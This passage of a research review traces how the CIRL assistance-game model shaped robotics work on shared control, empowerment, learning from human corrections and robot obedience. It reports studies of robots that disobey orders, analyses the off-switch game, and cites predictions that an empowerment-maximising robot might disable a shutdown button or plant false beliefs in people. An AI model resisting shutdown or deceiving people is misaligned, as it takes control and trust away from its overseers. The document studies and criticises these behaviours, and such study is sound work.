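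*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies two-way communication between a person and a team of robot scouts. They play an exploration game with several goals, some more important to the person than others. The robots estimate how much the person values each goal, and they explain their decisions so that the person can tell what they currently believe. According to *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an account from the Beijing research institute BIGAI, the robots' values matched the person's as early as a quarter of the way through the game, and people had an accurate picture of the robots' values about halfway through. The explanations supply information that real people would otherwise lack, because they can't work out a robot's belief exactly, as CIRL assumes the person can. Yuan and colleagues give as their reason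 that teams perform badly when their members misunderstand one another's values.

| Paper | Task | Is the reward hidden from the machine? | Can the person overrule the machine? | Is long-term or catastrophic risk among the stated reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman | Household chores | Yes | Yes, by moving objects, and the robot can't resist | No |
| Kleine Büning and colleagues | Getting through a maze | Yes | No, the machine commits to a plan first | No |
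| Qin and colleagues | Feeding, drinking and bathing | Partly, since it knows the task but not the preferences | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Drone-racing lessons | No, the learner's skill is hidden instead | No, the machine can override the person | Yes, in one sentence |
| Yuan and colleagues | Exploration game | Yes | The person guides the robots through feedback | No |

In all five papers, the machine uses people's behavior to infer something hidden. None of them includes the kind of veto studied in the off-switch game, which the machine could resist but has reason to accept.

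These are hand-picked papers about machines that help people, so they can't show what share of CIRL's readers care about catastrophe. A sample of safety papers would look very different. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, for example, is about the kind of veto that is missing from these papers. A paper's stated reasons also don't establish its authors' motives. Hadfield-Menell left some of his motives out of the CIRL paper, and a roboticist who worries about superintelligence may see no reason to mention it in a paper about dishwashers.

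### What "value alignment" came to mean

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a machine had to align its values with those of the people around it both to be helpful and "to pose no unwarranted risks". Many roboticists now use "value alignment" in a much narrower sense. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, use "value-aligned" for a robot that does household activities the way a person prefers, within physical limits. They argue that finishing the task isn't enough, and that a robot should learn preferences and apply them in future situations.

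The term "value alignment" has also become less clear about whose values count. Newman cites the CIRL paper for the idea that a robot's objectives should match a person's, but says value alignment doesn't specify which of them should adapt to the other. So he adds a rule that the robot must follow the human's preference, and calls the result "assistive value alignment". CIRL already had that rule, since the shared reward is the human's. For Yuan and colleagues, alignment includes the person coming to understand the robot's values, although the person's true values remain the standard. The roboticists Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah make a similar addition in what they call "transparent value alignment", in which the robot shows the person what it has inferred about their reward.

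None of this misuses the mathematics, since θ can stand for everything a person cares about or just for where they keep their mugs. But the shared name hides that the smaller problem is easier, because its mistakes can be corrected. If a robot puts the mugs in the wrong place, their owner will notice the next time they open the cupboard and can move them back, and the robot can learn from the mistake. With the kind of machine Wiener warned about, a correction may come too late to help.

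## What did the model change in shared control of robots?

Steering a robot arm with a pair of joysticks is slow because the arm can move in more ways than the joysticks can control. Shared autonomy makes it easier by letting a person and an automatic controller steer the robot together. The controller can't help much unless it has some idea of what the person is reaching for, so roboticists were dealing with hidden goals well before the CIRL paper. A shared-control system that looks like an assistance game may therefore not have been influenced by that paper.

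### What existed before 2016

In one early model, the hidden-goal MDP, Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this model as a special case of CIRL in which θ is a goal state.

Many roboticists used a simpler method. In policy blending, which Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa described in 2013, the controller guesses the most likely goal and mixes two commands:

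command = c × (robot's command for that goal) + (1 − c) × (person's command)

The weight c is the controller's confidence in its guess. In one version, c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off distance. The robot gives no help beyond D, and its share of the command grows as the hand approaches a target.

Blending commits the robot to one goal at a time, and the robot may not be confident of that goal until the person has almost reached it. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot help with every possible goal at once. It keeps a probability b(g) for each goal g and updates these by Bayes' rule as the person moves the joysticks. It then scores each action a by its average cost:

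Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(a)

Here Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then doing whatever is best for goal g. The robot picks the action with the lowest average cost. The method is called hindsight optimisation because it scores actions as if the robot would learn the true goal right after acting.

Suppose a robot hand is 50 cm from each of two cups. Both are 40 cm ahead, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. The robot gives the left cup a probability of 0.6 and the right cup 0.4. The penalty for a move is the distance left to travel after the next 10 cm.

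| Next 10 cm | Distance left if the person wants the left cup | Distance left if the person wants the right cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the left cup | 40.0 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| Towards the right cup | 48.2 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Straight ahead | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

Straight ahead is the best of these three moves, although it isn't the best move for either cup. Heading directly for the left cup becomes better only when its probability passes about 0.7. Under blending with a cut-off of 40 cm, the person would get no help yet. At 20 cm from the nearest cup, half of the command would come from the robot, and if it had guessed the wrong cup, the person would have to steer against it.

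Averaging can also prevent worse mistakes. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it with pursuing one goal, chosen at random according to the goals' probabilities. In a puzzle with doors and keys, the quickest route to the most likely goal sometimes made another goal unreachable. The averaging assistant kept both goals reachable. But in a problem where the assistant's inferences about the goal were wrong, averaging failed, while the random choice sometimes helped by chance.

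Javdani and colleagues tested hindsight optimisation on ten people with experience in robotics, who used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They were faster with it than with blending, and used the joysticks less. Even so, they leaned towards blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred hindsight optimisation). With so few people, this difference wasn't statistically significant. One participant had become faster with the new method but still disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, extended the method to people and robots working side by side. There it reduced idle time and collisions compared with methods that first predict a single goal.

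### The person as a player

Before CIRL, these robots already inferred a person's hidden goal from the person's actions. CIRL added the assumption that the person knows the robot is learning, and can teach it and adapt to it.

This changes what the robot can learn from the same behaviour. If the person in the two-cup example leaves the joysticks alone, Javdani and colleagues' robot moves ahead and its probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. In an assistance game, the two players could have a code in which the person pushes left for the left cup and does nothing for the right one. If the person did nothing, the robot would then know to fetch the cup on the right. What the robot learns from an action depends on everything the person would have done in other cases, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls a distinctive feature of assistance games.

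A CIRL robot can also have a reason to ask the person what they want, whereas a robot using hindsight optimisation never does, because it assumes it is about to find out anyway. Javdani and colleagues considered this an advantage, since constant questions would probably annoy people.

The study by Javdani and colleagues shows why a model of shared control needs to account for people adapting to the robot's help. Some participants who liked the new method changed how they drove, letting the robot do most of the work and nudging it only to choose between objects. Others often pushed against it. The model assumed that people ignore the help they are getting, and the researchers hoped to remove this assumption by turning the model into a stochastic game, an MDP with more than one player. They wrote this in 2015, a year before CIRL proposed such a game.

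### Learning to help by trial and error

Not all later work built on the 2016 game. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) start from hindsight optimisation and don't cite the CIRL paper, which Dragan co-wrote. They wanted a method that worked without a model of the robot's physics, a list of possible goals or a model of the user.

The controller, called a copilot, is a neural network that takes the robot's sensor readings and the person's current command and estimates the long-run value of each action. It learns these values by trial and error from two rewards. One covers things that every user wants, such as not tipping over, and the other indicates at the end of each attempt whether the person got what they wanted. The copilot isn't given a set of goals, so it has to learn to use any clues to the goal in the person's commands.

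The copilot then measures each action's value above that of the worst action, rules out any action worth less than (1 − α) times the best, and takes whichever remaining action is closest to the person's command. If three actions are worth 10, 7 and 0 and α is 0.4, the cut-off is 6. The copilot will follow a command for the action worth 7, but if the person asks for the one worth 0, it takes the more similar of the other two. At α = 1 no action is ruled out, so the copilot always follows the command.

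Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which the copilot can't see. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed successfully 15% of the time alone and 29% with the copilot, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. The copilot alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. Twelve people then played 30 games with the copilot and 30 without it, and all of them landed more often and crashed less with its help. In a smaller test, four people flew a real drone to a landing pad while pointing its camera at an object known only to them, and they also did better with the copilot.

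This work keeps the hidden goal and, less explicitly, the use of human acts as evidence, but it doesn't treat the person as a player. Reddy and colleagues write that, for the copilot, the user is "part of the external environment", which is how Fern and colleagues had treated people. They leave the problem of users adapting to the copilot for later. They also found that when the set of landing sites was known and the model of the slow pilot was roughly correct, a copilot that explicitly inferred the goal by Bayes' rule did better than one that had to discover the clues itself.

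### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, cite CIRL in their first paragraph as the formal statement of the problem, and then propose to help without inferring the goal at all. Their robot tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state it leads to:

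E(s) = max I(actions; final state | s)

When nothing happens by chance, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states they can reach in a given time. Someone who can reach eight squares of a grid has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone trapped on one square by a box has none. A robot that moves the box helps that person, wherever they want to go.

Du and colleagues argue that goal inference fails when the robot has a wrong model of the person or when its list of possible goals omits the true one. They simulated a person in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and a robot that could move the blocks. When the robot had a list of two goals that included the right one, inference succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person took 2.6 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the right goal was missing, and to 50% when the robot considered every square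 a possible goal. The empowerment robot always succeeded, but the person averaged 4.8 steps. The inference robot failed by putting a block on the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no more evidence, so neither moved again.

Twenty people also played Lunar Lander with two copilots. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot that had an empowerment bonus and 17% of the time with the one that didn't. This is good evidence that the bonus helps, but it doesn't show that a robot can help without inferring the person's goal. Both copilots were rewarded for landing at the person's chosen site and stored the person's last 20 commands, so both could still learn to infer where the site was.

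Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, adapted the notation of CIRL and made empowerment practical in larger settings. They train one network to score how likely each future state is given the person's current action, and another to score it without that action as input. The robot's reward is the difference between the two scores, which measures how much the action mattered. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the person's reward and 69 for one that moved at random. Inference was therefore a weak baseline here, since it did worse than random movement. The "human" cook was also a program, and Myers and colleagues did not test their method on real people.

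They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of their empowerment, so raising empowerment raises the lower bound on that reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world. Real goals aren't spread this way. For example, someone in a kitchen is much more likely to want soup than onions on the floor.

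The same research group then moved from robots to programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find that point, they use a model to estimate how likely each continuation is and cut the suggestion off when the probability gets too low. Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% preferred the new assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%.

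None of these systems includes a veto that the machine could resist, or comes with an argument meant to hold for machines more capable than people. They differ on the other two features of the safety argument.

| Method | Cites CIRL? | Does it serve a hidden goal? | Are human acts evidence about the goal? | Is there a veto the machine could resist? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues | No, it came earlier | Yes | Yes | No | Help before the goal is certain |
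| Reddy and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, through the network | No, the copilot can replace commands | Fewer assumptions about the task and user |
| Du and colleagues | Yes | Only in the lander game | Only in the lander game | No | Inference fails with a wrong model, and people should keep their autonomy |
| Myers and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Inference is hard, and a slightly wrong reward can cause serious harm |
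| Ellis and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, people can reject suggestions but the assistant can't resist | Better suggestions without costly human feedback |

### Is it safer not to guess?

The case for dropping goal inference is that a robot can't act on a wrong guess about what people want if it never makes one. The block on top of the goal is a small example of the danger, and a more capable machine that guessed wrong could do far more damage.

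Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They put a bystander in a small grid with a user and the user's assistant, and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant moved at random. This happened in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred the user's goal, depending on what the assistant could do. The difference was small for weak assistants and largest for assistants that could freeze the bystander in place (27% compared with 96%).

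Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The empowerment assistant calculates the user's prospects as if bystanders move at random, so it has less to gain from freezing one. Its better record may therefore come from this detail of the calculation rather than from any concern for the bystander. In one layout, an empowerment assistant that could push boxes but not pull them even harmed the bystander by moving onto the bystander's goal and staying there, which the goal-inferring assistant did not do.

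The main objection is that people often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which limits where a family can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would try to prevent it. Du and colleagues saw a version of the problem in Lunar Lander. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can still go anywhere.

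Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the most explicit safety case for this approach, which they intend for highly capable general-purpose systems. They contrast it with assistance games, which need a true human goal that a machine can identify. Their robot forms no beliefs about what anyone wants. It tries to increase the number of goals people could reach, giving more credit for goals they can reach reliably and the most weight to the people with the least power. The work is theoretical so far.

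This robot still needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient errors in either could lead it into wishful thinking. So there is still a risk of misspecification, but the mistake would now be about what people could want and how they behave, instead of what they do want.

The robot also loses the reason for deference in the off-switch game, where a robot lets a person switch it off because it can learn from the person's decision whether its action was good. A robot that forms no beliefs about people's goals can't learn this. Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would usually let people pause it, since pausing it is one more thing people can do. But it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. They also expect that it might give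 people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals. They are not sure that such behaviour is undesirable, because it would occur only when it increased human power overall. The disabled button is a serious problem for anyone worried about losing control of a capable machine, and the machine's own estimate of how useful it is to people is a poor reason to accept it.

Assistance games can also account for keeping people's options open. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studies a version in which the assistant learns the true reward only after a delay. Until then, its best policy balances the reward it expects against its ability to serve a range of possible rewards later. Ellis and colleagues likewise call empowerment a special case of assistance games that uses a proxy for the person's reward.

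Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course: the robot starts by weighting all possible goals equally and adjusts the weights as it learns about the person. With two cups on the table, such a robot would move ahead, then turn left as the person's pushes favoured the left cup, much as Javdani and colleagues' robot did in 2015.

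## How do robots learn a person's goals from corrections?

In shared control, the person steers all the time, and the robot usually has to work out where they want to go. A robot that works alone gets evidence only when somebody steps in, and it may instead have to learn how they want the job done. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table while its owner sits nearby. The arm holds the mug so high that a fall would break it, so the owner pushes the arm down.

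Most robot arms that work near people give way when pushed, but return to their planned path when the person lets go. The usual method, impedance control, makes the arm move as if a spring tied it to that path. This protects people from a rigid machine, but the robot treats every push as a disturbance, so someone who wants it to carry a mug lower has to hold the arm down until the mug reaches the table. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that a push is information about the robot's objective, because people often push a robot on purpose when it is doing something wrong. If the robot was following its objective correctly when someone corrected it, the objective must be wrong.

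### From a push to a goal

Bajcsy and colleagues give the robot a reward with two parts:

reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of measurements, called features, such as how close the mug is to the table or to a laptop. θ holds the weight of each feature, which only the person knows. The second part is a penalty for the effort of the person's push, u, so the robot does best when it does the job properly without help. In the human model, people tend to choose pushes that lead to a high reward. The result is a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state.

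Solving that POMDP exactly would take far too long while somebody is holding the arm, so the robot uses a shortcut:

1. It plans the best path for its current estimate of θ.
2. When the person pushes, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. It assumes that the person wanted this bent path.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and changes the weights in proportion to the difference: new θ = old θ + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path).
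4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that one.

Suppose the planned path scores 4 for closeness to the table, the bent path scores 6, and α is 0.1. The weight on closeness then rises by 0.2, and the robot keeps the mug lower for the rest of the trip. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer version of the work, that learning a weight has an advantage over simply following the bent path, because the weight carries over. After a push towards one table, the robot also stays closer to the next one.

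Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a seven-jointed arm that was carrying a cup. They did three tasks, one each for correcting the arm when it tilted the cup, held it too high, or carried it over a laptop. Each person corrected both the learning arm and an ordinary arm with impedance control. They pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, they rated the learning arm 5.1 and the ordinary arm 1.7. They didn't find the learning arm any more predictable, and one person thought a hard enough push made it "fall into another mode".

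These are large differences for such a small study, but the robot had an easy problem. Only one weight was wrong in each task, and the researchers had already given the robot the relevant feature and shown participants the path to aim for. So the study shows that a robot can learn the weight of a known feature from pushes, but not that it can discover which features matter to a person.

The 2017 paper doesn't cite CIRL, although Dragan co-wrote both papers. Losey and colleagues make the connection in a footnote, where they call a CIRL game the most general formulation of the problem. In their version, the robot can't see the reward and treats human actions as evidence about it, but the person corrects mistakes without planning how to teach the robot.

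### A best estimate or a full belief?

A CIRL robot keeps a probability distribution over θ, but Bajcsy and colleagues' robot keeps only the most probable value. Losey and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulation where the person either did or didn't want the cup near the table. When the simulated person pushed as the human model predicted, the robot with the full distribution had a regret (the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) of 0.55, and the robot with one estimate had 0.62. They considered the difference negligible compared with the improvement over a robot that doesn't learn. However, neither robot could ask questions or act to find out more, so the full distribution had few chances to be useful.

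Suppose a robot estimates a 55% chance that its owner doesn't mind it carrying coffee over a laptop. If it keeps only the most probable answer, it carries the coffee over the laptop just as it would if the chance were 99%. A robot that keeps both probabilities could ask first, or take a slightly longer route in case the owner does mind.

A robot that keeps only a single estimate of a person's goals also loses the reason to defer that it would have in the off-switch game, where the benefit of waiting for the person's decision grows with the variance of the robot's belief. A single estimate has no variance, so by that calculation the robot never gains by waiting. A robot arm of this kind still gives way when its owner pushes it, but only because its controller acts like a spring. It would give way just as easily if it were certain that the owner was wrong.

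Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, restored some of the uncertainty by using a Kalman filter, a standard method that updates both an estimate and its variance after each observation. The robot could then seek out informative corrections and avoid relying on weights with uncertain estimates, and it learned faster.

### Accidental corrections

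People find it hard to push an arm with seven joints in exactly the right way. If the owner's downward push also tilts the mug, the robot increases the weight on tilting too, and the owner then has to undo the mistake. Losey and colleagues reduced this problem by having the robot update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In a simulation, a clumsy person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body had to make corrections during an average of 5.24 time steps with the original robot and 3.56 with the new one.

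They then tested both versions on twelve people. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, the new version, which changes one weight at a time, learned the goal more accurately. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. People didn't need significantly less time or force to correct the new version in either task. A better assumption about how people push still made the robot less likely to learn the opposite of what they meant, without better sensors or planning.

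### A written reward is also evidence

The same reasoning applies to the person who programs the robot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on every map she thinks of, but none of her maps has lava. When the robot meets lava, it drives straight through because her reward doesn't penalise it.

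Their solution is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about the reward she intended. The robot assumes that she probably wrote something that produces good behaviour on her own maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces on the training maps)

β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Since her maps have no lava, every possible weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her reward is therefore strong evidence about grass and no evidence about lava, and the robot's belief about lava stays as wide as it was at the start.

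This belief alone doesn't protect the robot. Suppose it thinks that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that crossing saves steps worth 2. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The lava route could be worth −8, so the robot goes around.

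In their simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature for each terrain. It also coped better than a robot that took its reward literally when two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings, because it headed for a target that both sensors detected. It was less reliable when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only grass, dirt and targets. The robot then had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out where her reward couldn't be trusted. Alice was a program in all of these tests, so they don't show whether real engineers make the mistakes assumed in the model.

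Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that always assumes the worst would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that having the robot ask follow-up questions would work better. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the robot ask its designer to choose between reward functions, and it did substantially better in new environments than with the original method. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let designers write a reward for each environment and had the robot combine them as separate pieces of evidence.

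Inverse reward design kept more of the safety argument than the work on pushes did. It was explicitly meant to prevent side effects and reward hacking (collecting reward in a way the designer didn't intend), and its robot becomes more cautious because it is uncertain. But that caution depends on a worst-case rule that a designer has to add, whereas the robot in the off-switch game needs no extra rule.

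### One formula for pushes, demonstrations and the off switch

By 2020 researchers had separate methods for learning from many kinds of human behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that most of them fit one formula. It treats whatever the person does as a choice c from a set of options C:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C

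A reward function can score a robot's path but not a push or a button press, so the function ψ maps each of the person's options to robot behaviour. To use the formula, a designer has to decide what else the person could have done and which behaviour each option corresponds to.

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | Robot behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a path | Demonstrated any other path | That path |
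| Pushes the arm | Pushed it in any other way | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it on | The path so far, then standing still |
| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | What the robot does in training with that reward |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and thinks there is a 50% chance that its owner minds. Stopping is worth 0 either way. Crossing is worth −2 if the owner minds and +2 if not, and β is 1. The owner switches the robot off. An owner who minds does this with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and one who doesn't mind does it with probability 0.12. The robot's probability that the owner minds therefore rises from 50% to 88%. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence, such as a push away from the rug, would raise it to 98%.

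Jeon and colleagues extended the "off" option in the off-switch game from a single decision to a whole task. The original game was used to study whether a robot would leave its off switch working, but their formula doesn't include the option of disabling it. It treats the switch as one more source of data, which the robot learns from only after someone has managed to press it.

The kind of correction a person chooses may also be evidence of what they want. Someone who switches a robot off could have pushed it or spoken to it instead, so they probably thought stopping it was better. In one set of tests, robots that could choose which kind of feedback to request did best by asking for demonstrations early on and comparisons between two paths later.

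What the robot infers depends on the designer's list of options, which nobody can observe directly. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the human is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), earlier methods for combining several kinds of feedback needed either prior information about the tasks people have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best path. Both requirements are awkward while a person is holding the robot's arm, and the paper's method is meant to avoid them.

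### When no goal explains the push

All of these methods assume that the robot can represent the person's true goal. If the owner wants the cup upright but the robot has no feature for tilt, it will attribute the owner's push to a feature it does have, perhaps distance from the table. Keeping a full probability distribution over goals doesn't solve this, because the probabilities always add up to 1 across the goals the robot can represent, even when the true goal isn't one of them.

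In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot estimate β along with the person's goal. β measures how reliably people choose, and designers normally fix it. If the estimate is low for every goal the robot considers, the person looks random whatever they are assumed to want. Either they are acting at random or the robot's set of possible goals doesn't include the right one.

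For pushes, the robot finds the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its estimate of β is proportional to

1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)

Suppose a push of 1 unit straight down would have been enough to lower the cup. If the person pushed with 1.2 units, the difference in squared force is 0.44, so they were probably trying to lower it. If they pushed with 5 units, mostly sideways, the difference is 24 and the estimate is about 55 times lower, because someone who wanted a lower cup would be unlikely to push that way. The robot uses data from earlier pushes to turn this estimate into a probability that it understands the correction, and it changes its weights less when the probability is low.

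Twelve people corrected a robot arm using this method and using a fixed β. The two methods did equally well when the robot had the relevant feature. When it didn't, the new method ended up closer to the desired behaviour, and people reported less unwanted learning. The new method still couldn't learn the missing goal, so its only advantage was that it did less damage to what the robot already had right.

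The method can also fail without any sign of trouble. In another test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot couldn't represent. From one starting position, some of their paths happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as robots consider richer sets of goals, because some wrong goal will nearly always fit a single correction. More varied evidence would help. Their method also can't tell whether the robot is missing a goal or has the wrong model of how people push.

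What the robot should do when it doesn't understand matters more for safety than the detection itself. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask, while an assistive robot could dismiss the correction and carry on with its task. Carrying on is reasonable for an arm that people can still push. But it means that the person has the least influence exactly when the robot's idea of their goals is most wrong, which would be a dangerous rule for a machine that people couldn't hold back. (Whether a machine with the wrong list of goals should obey at all is a further question.)

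### Language and learned policies

A push conveys little about the reason for it, so recent systems let people add the reason in words. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines pushes with spoken or written comments to estimate the same kind of feature weights. In one test with a robot arm, the error in the weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and language. The error was 0.043 when the update used only language, but the language model's prompt already described the push.

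Other researchers still assume that the person has a reward the robot can't observe, but they have looked for new evidence about it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the moment a person steps in, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses changes people make to the robot's surroundings. Both papers cite the 2017 work on pushes.

A bigger change came with vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These networks needn't have a θ to update. According to *OopsieRecover* (2026), methods that correct robots by imitation generally treat a correction as one more example of what to do in a given situation. The robot no longer ignores the correction, but it learns the movement without the reason for it, so people have to repeat the correction in many similar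 situations.

*OopsieRecover* returns to inferring why a person corrected the robot. A second model uses the scene, the robot's failed attempt, the person's correction and their description of it to generate possible explanations. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots completed an average of 61.0% of each task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and the corrections carried over to new objects and scenes. This is close to how Bajcsy and colleagues wanted robots to learn from a push, except that the lesson is expressed in sentences instead of numerical weights.

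*BEE* (2026) also estimates uncertainty from corrections, by measuring how consistently people correct each part of a movement. The robot stays close to what people did where their corrections are consistent, and has more freedom to find something better by trial and error where they vary. This is nearly the opposite of how uncertainty works in the off-switch game, where it is a reason to defer. On precise tasks, *BEE* had an average success rate of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

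## Did robotics keep the idea that an uncertain machine should defer?

Suppose a kitchen robot is about to put a metal bowl in the microwave. If its owner pulls its arm towards a plastic bowl and the robot chooses plastic from then on, it has learned from a correction. If it stops to check which bowl to use, it has asked for help. If the owner reaches for the off switch, and the robot could lock the switch but has reason not to, it has left the owner's veto intact.

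Asking for help, accepting a veto and learning from being switched off are easy to confuse, because in each case an uncertain robot lets a person change what it does. But a robot that asks for help decides when its owner gets a say, so it never asks when it is confidently wrong, while a veto leaves that decision to the owner. A robot can also learn from being switched off without ever having had a reason to allow it.

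Robots that learn from corrections are common, and much research since 2023 has studied robots that ask for help. Work on whether a machine would let people keep their power to veto its actions has remained almost entirely theoretical.

### When a robot should disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that hears an order at every step and can either follow it or do something else. As in CIRL, only the person knows θ. The robot learns about it from the orders, some of which are bad. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it gets by choosing for itself:

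Δ = E[reward of the robot's choice − reward of following the order]

Suppose the owner gets 10 from the drink they prefer and 4 from the other, but asks for the wrong one 20% of the time. An obedient robot earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 on average. Another robot starts out considering tea and coffee equally likely to be the owner's preference, then hears four orders for tea and one for coffee. The probability that the owner prefers tea is now 64/65, or about 98%, so the robot should bring tea even if the next order is for coffee. If the owner does prefer tea, this robot earns 10 each time, 1.2 more than the obedient robot's average, and disobeys one order in five on average.

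Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot acts on its average estimate of θ and, in expectation, never does worse than an obedient one. It obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence of θ.

This holds only if the robot's model is right. Suppose the owner wants coffee after a bad night, but the robot has no way to represent sleep. It treats the orders for coffee as mistakes and brings tea, so the owner would be better off with a robot that always obeys. In simulations, robots that were missing relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one.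 Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

The way the robot estimates θ also matters. The optimal robot starts with a prior belief, which can lead it to reject even the first order it hears. A robot that picks whichever θ makes the orders most likely will follow the first order if any θ could make that order the best one. This second robot can therefore test its model by obeying ten orders regardless and checking how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to obey that order. If the rate is well below 100%, the robot is probably missing features and should go on obeying. In the simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse.

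Milli and colleagues wanted robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now to "err on the side of obedience". They gave catastrophic threats to humanity as one reason to care. Their robot can resist a person's orders, so this is the closest that work on robots came to the off-switch game, but they tested it only in simulation. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a human-robot interaction benchmark for robot disobedience, cites their work alongside research on trust in automation.

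### Robots that ask

Much of the recent work on asking starts from KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. They wanted a robot that plans with a language model to notice when an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous. It works like this:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
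2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The program keeps every option that scores above a threshold.
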